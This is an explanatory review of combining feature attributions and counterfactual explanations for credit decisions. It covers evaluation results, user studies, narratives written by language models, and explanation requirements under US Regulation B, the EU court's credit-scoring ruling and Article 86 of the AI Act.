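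Patterns inferred from a single SHAP explanation can fail on other words. In one film review, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02, which might suggest that strongly positive words score high and common words like "for" have little effect. Zhou and colleagues tested the first pattern as a rule that words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more. The rule covers 1.6% of words and is right 3.1% of the time. To make it right 90% of the time, they had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, which cut the rule's sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. The second pattern held more often but still failed for more than a third of common words.

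Looking at more examples helped only to a limited extent. With ten explanations, only one of the approaches tested produced a rule with a validity above 80%, and only for common words. The researchers then wrote nine rules by hand, with help from software, in about three hours. Together these rules covered every word and had a validity of 89.4%, but their ranges were so wide that a random score would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time.

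ExSum measures whether explanations follow a pattern, but explanations can follow a pattern and still be wrong. A method that gave every word a score of zero would get a perfect result on all three measures. ExSum therefore needs to be combined with a test of fidelity. It would be useful for hybrid methods that compute scores for one person at a time. For example, an auditor who saw that income had the highest CF-SHAP score in ten refusals could state that as a rule and check it on the remaining refusals.

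### What the comparisons of hybrid methods show

The table lists the main tests of the hybrid methods, along with LENS and SNRE, which score necessity and sufficiency.

| Method | What was tested | Data | Criterion from the method's authors? | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | error in estimated boundary values | five tabular datasets | yes | its authors |
| LORE | surrogate fit, and whether counterfactual rules work | three tabular datasets | partly | its authors |
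| Frequency scores | necessity, sufficiency, counterfactual-ability, plausibility | HELOC, Lending Club, Adult | partly | Albini and colleagues (2023) |
| CF-SHAP | counterfactual-ability, plausibility | HELOC, Lending Club, wine | yes | its authors |
| CF-SHAP | necessity, sufficiency | HELOC, Lending Club, Adult | no | mostly the same team |
| CounterShapley | whether it scores the features a model uses | a small decision tree | yes | its authors |
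| COLA | effect kept after removing changes | four tabular datasets | yes | its authors |
| LENS | how often its sets preserve the prediction | German Credit | yes | its authors |
| LENS | necessity and sufficiency of a region | four tabular datasets | no | Chen and colleagues |
| SNRE | necessity and sufficiency of a region | four tabular datasets | yes | its authors |

Every test in the table comes from the developers of the method or of a rival. The most useful outside evidence is indirect and comes from the COLA experiments, which support CF-SHAP's use of counterfactuals as the background. Chen and colleagues' test of LENS is less informative because of the conversion it required. The CEL benchmark is broader, but it compares counterfactual methods and doesn't score attributions.

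In the comparison with the most criteria, Albini and colleagues (2023) scored variants of CF-SHAP and of frequency scores on four measures. The SHAP-based variants performed about equally well on all four, apart from some differences in plausibility on Lending Club. The frequency scores varied much more, depending on whether needless changes were first removed from the counterfactuals. How the counterfactuals are prepared may therefore matter more than which Shapley variant is applied to them.

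A fair comparison would run LIME, SHAP, plain counterfactuals and the hybrid methods on the same models and cases, with the same number of queries. Methods that need counterfactuals would all use the same ones, and every attribution would come with equally good directions, so that CF-SHAP couldn't score higher on its directions alone. A team with no method of its own would choose the criteria in advance.

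Some of the models should have known workings that are hard to explain, such as features that can replace one another, or an unused feature that is correlated with an important one. Anyone with access to an ordinary opaque model can still check the answers to many questions about it. For example, researchers could use each explanation to predict how the model's output changes if income rises by £2,000 and debts fall by £3,000, and then query the model. They would need to test changes to several features at once, because CLEAR's one-feature test can't detect when an explanation omits an interaction between features. They should also record how often advice fails after the model is retrained.

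Plain counterfactuals are an important baseline for judging hybrid methods, since no attribution can give better advice on changing a model's output than the counterfactual that takes the least effort to carry out. To improve on this baseline, a hybrid's scores or equation would have to help people predict how the model responds to changes that the counterfactual doesn't cover.

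## What people and the law ask of an explanation

Finding out whether a combined explanation helps people requires testing it on people, and few developers do this. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method include any user evaluation. The controlled studies below mostly tested one kind of explanation at a time, so they give only indirect evidence about combinations.

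User studies measure how highly people rate an explanation (satisfaction), how well they can predict the model's output (the usual test of objective understanding), and how often they reach the right answer with the model's help (decision quality). These measures often diverge.

### Attributions against counterfactuals

Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. They randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, ordinary "point" counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. For the loan applicant, a point counterfactual is an income of £39,000. An interval counterfactual could be an income of £39,000 to £45,000 with debts of £4,000 to £12,000, since the model accepts every combination in those ranges.

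In the first task, participants saw a house's features, the model's predicted price and the explanation given to their group, if any, then estimated the true price. The table shows regression coefficients, adjusted for gender, education and age, that compare each group's errors with those of the group given no explanation. A negative coefficient means smaller errors. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

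| Explanation | Effect on error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so the other two may be about as good as interval counterfactuals. They nevertheless say their results clearly show that interval counterfactuals are superior.

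In the second task, participants saw only the features and guessed both the true price and the model's prediction. No group did significantly better than another at either. People had apparently not learned from the explanations how the model behaves, so the smaller errors in the first task may have a different cause. In the third task, people could let the model set the price or estimate it themselves, and the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. Interval counterfactuals may therefore have improved estimates in the first task simply because people who saw them stayed closer to the model's prediction. The extra reliance disappeared when three of the ten features were missing.

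Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, also found that counterfactuals improved people's overall accuracy even though people found them less understandable. Their 288 participants played the lender and judged eight loan applications. The study compared decisions made without a model, with a model alone, and with a model plus explanations based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. Feature-based explanations did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help did. When the model was right, counterfactuals increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort.

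Relying more on a model is harmful when the model is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised diabetics on insulin. People followed the advice even when it was incorrect.

Attributions have sometimes done better. Cau and Spano summarise an experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, which compared feature importance, feature contributions, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals. When participants knew something about the subject, feature contributions (attributions in the sense used here) met more of the researchers' goals, which were understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty, and trust that matched its reliability.

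Developers who measure only how satisfying people find an explanation can misjudge how well people understand the system. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, 2022) describes a study in which 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple system. The volunteers predicted more accurately with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but not more accurately than with causal explanations, which state a reason ("refused because the income was too low"). They nevertheless found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations and trusted them more.

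### More context and more counterfactuals

Extra information can improve both attributions and counterfactuals. Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, built two interfaces for non-experts and tested them in a laboratory. One used attributions to explain the price of motor insurance. People understood the attributions better when the interface added context about the model and about insurance, and let them explore the explanation. The other used counterfactuals for a loan application. People understood several counterfactuals better than a single one, and helping people compare them seemed a promising way to increase satisfaction.

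These results give some support to the view that attributions need better labels. However, Bove's interface presented the context in a form designed for non-experts, which is very different from a checklist of background datasets and sampling settings. The result for several counterfactuals is more directly useful, because DiCE already produces them.

Counterfactuals that cover a group of cases seem to help only a little more than individual ones. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) compared single counterfactuals, group counterfactuals, and group counterfactuals with a hint. Accuracy rose between training and testing in all three conditions, but tended to rise more with the group versions. The differences were modest, perhaps because participants were already accurate during training and had little room to improve. Confidence, satisfaction and trust also improved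 modestly.

### Which counterfactuals people prefer

People often prefer a counterfactual other than the closest one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers, whose preferences matched the usual proximity measure in only 63.81% of cases. One reason may be that people and developers disagree about how much effort a change takes. Choudhury and colleagues used a further study to build a model of how people choose, which predicted the preferred counterfactual 84.37% of the time. The pilot is small, but it is a reason for caution about any test that uses a standard distance to measure how much effort a change takes, including the counterfactual-ability test of CF-SHAP.

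In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals on seven qualities, including fairness, completeness and complexity. Feasibility and trust best predicted overall satisfaction. Trust meant believing that the suggested changes would bring about the intended result. This fits the technical literature's emphasis on actionability and validity. But the same people gave all the ratings, so someone who generally liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything. The trust ratings also don't measure whether the changes would actually work.

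### Reading too much into an explanation

Readers often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were good at understanding what an explanation stated but struggled to recognise what it left open. Explanations that people found easy were also likely to mislead them. Counterfactuals were harder to understand, but people were less likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. People also recognised gaps more often when the explained model was a logistic regression than when it was a decision tree.

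The loan applicant could misread either kind of explanation. They might conclude from an income score of −0.45 that income matters most for everyone, though the score covers only this application. They might also conclude that debts don't matter after learning that an income of £39,000 would have been enough.

A bank could warn people about the limits of each explanation. Xuan, who led the study of over-interpretation, and several colleagues discuss this remedy in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025). One of their examples is a note telling a patient that glucose matters most in their own case but not necessarily in others. They think such notes help to prevent overgeneralisation, but see several problems:

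- An explanation leaves out too much for anyone to list it all.
- A warning works only if people understand it and know how to apply it.
- It doesn't teach people anything more about the model, and it may reduce their trust.

### Showing both kinds together

Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations so that each corrects likely misreadings of the other, and recommend attributions with counterfactuals as one such pair. In their example, a model predicts someone's risk of a heart attack, and cholesterol has the highest attribution. The person might think that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough, but the counterfactual recommends lower blood pressure and more exercise. Someone who saw only the counterfactual might think that those two features matter most, which the attribution corrects.

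They want the second explanation to add information while sharing enough with the first for people to connect them. If $X$ is the first explanation and $Y$ the second, the information gained is

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$, and $I(X;Y)$ is the overlap. Xuan and colleagues suggest using such things as the number of features to estimate $H$, but they don't explain how to calculate the overlap. The measure therefore can't yet settle which of two real pairs is better.

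Their criteria also seem too strict about overlap. A decision rule gives conditions sufficient for a refusal, while a counterfactual identifies something necessary for it, yet they consider the two largely redundant, which would count against LORE.

Even the recommended pair of explanations can mislead. A loan applicant who received both the SHAP scores and the £39,000 counterfactual might still wrongly expect paying off debts to work just as well. A third statement could correct this, but each correction would lengthen the refusal letter.

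Xuan and colleagues have not tested the pairs on users. They plan to find out whether pairs prevent more misunderstandings than warnings do, and whether pairs require too much effort from users. Cau and Spano also suggest combining styles of explanation, but base this on results for each style separately.

### Narratives written by language models

A language model could turn the separate pieces into ordinary prose. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri et al., 2025) does this for counterfactuals from DiCE.

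1. A small language model receives the original case, the counterfactual and a description of the dataset, and writes three draft explanations.
2. Another model, the refiner, compares the drafts, resolves contradictions and writes one narrative.

Both models learn the task from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. All three drafts describe the same counterfactual, so the method doesn't combine several counterfactuals into one account. Giorgi and colleagues cite work by Fredes and Vitrià in which language models do explain sets of counterfactuals.

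To check accuracy, Giorgi and colleagues have the language model also list the features with their old and new values. A program compares this list with the real data. The strictest score is the share of narratives whose lists contain no errors:

$$\text{PFF}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\tilde F_e=F_e\bigr]$$

Here $E$ is the set of narratives, $F_e$ contains the true values for narrative $e$, and $\tilde F_e$ contains the values in the model's list. The table gives results on census data and Titanic passenger data. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, and every model except the teacher was trained for the task.

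| Language model | Adult (income) | Titanic (survival) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, no refiner | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| 3 billion, no refiner | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 billion, with a 3-billion refiner | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| 32 billion (teacher) | 86.5% | 59.0% |

On the census data, the refiner doubled the smallest model's score, but the 3-billion-parameter model did just as well without drafts from another model. The improvement may therefore come from using a larger model rather than from merging drafts. Merging looks more useful on the Titanic data, though 22% of the lists still contained an error. These models are very small by current standards, so a newer one would probably copy the values more reliably.

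A bigger problem is that the check covers only the list, not the reasoning in the prose. The instructions also ask the language model to assess how much each change mattered and to discuss interactions. In one example, the narrative gave occupation as the main reason for a change in predicted income, with marital status adding to it. The accuracy scores don't test such claims. Giorgi and colleagues could have tested them easily, because the model they were explaining was a decision tree only four levels deep. A bank with an opaque model could compute CounterShapley scores for the changes and have the language model report those.

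Fifteen people also rated the narratives from 1 to 5. The version with a refiner averaged 4.0 to 4.6 on the five questions, compared with 2.9 to 3.2 for the smallest model alone. The questions covered clarity and coherence, not whether people could predict the opaque model's behaviour. If clear explanations are more likely to mislead, as the research on over-interpretation suggests, the claims in a narrative still need to be checked even when people rate it as clear.

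### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

In the United States, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals. The statement of reasons must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. Lenders cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. They generally give at most four reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limits.

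An attribution suits this requirement because it ranks the features that counted against the applicant. A counterfactual alone doesn't meet it, because the features it changes may not be the principal reasons. For instance, "Earn £39,000" leaves out the applicant's debts. The regulation doesn't require lenders to say what would have led to approval. According to its official interpretation, they needn't explain how a factor counted against someone either, so "length of residence" can be an acceptable reason.

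The official interpretation allows more than one method of choosing which reasons to give for a refusal based on a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or among all applicants. The first comparison resembles CF-SHAP and the second resembles ordinary SHAP. They can produce different reasons for the same refusal, so lenders keep some of the freedom under the law that Bordt and colleagues worry about.

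### The EU court's ruling on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of automated credit assessments on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

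According to the EU court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. Providing the algorithm alone isn't enough. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The judgment also requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

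A counterfactual is a natural way to describe a variation that would have changed the result, but the court suggests this information and doesn't always require it. A counterfactual also can't show which data the company used, because it omits the features it leaves unchanged. An attribution can help show this, if the company avoids comparisons that give a score of zero to data the model used. LIME's equation describes an imitation of the model, but the court asks for the procedure "actually applied".

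If a company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The authority or court can therefore see information the applicant might not get. National law can't exclude such information with a blanket rule.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It could therefore matter most when a bank employee makes the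 final decision using a model's output, because the GDPR's rules concern decisions based solely on automated processing.

An attribution could help identify the main elements of a decision, but it doesn't describe the system's role in the procedure, such as whether an employee could overrule it. Article 86 doesn't mention explaining what would have changed the result, which a counterfactual would show. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would be a reason to include a counterfactual, but it is BEUC's position, not part of the article.

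Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for credit scoring and similar uses to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86.

The right may still have little effect for now, because Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are among those postponed. The amended Act also generally exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. It is therefore unclear whether someone refused a loan today could use Article 86 against a bank with an existing model.

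| Legal text | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | can supply the principal reasons | not required, and not enough alone |
| EU court's ruling | can help show which data counted and how | fits the suggested information about a different result |
| Article 86 | can help identify the main elements | not mentioned |

None of these texts requires both kinds of explanation. The EU court's ruling comes closest, but a company that provided both would still have to describe how its assessment works.
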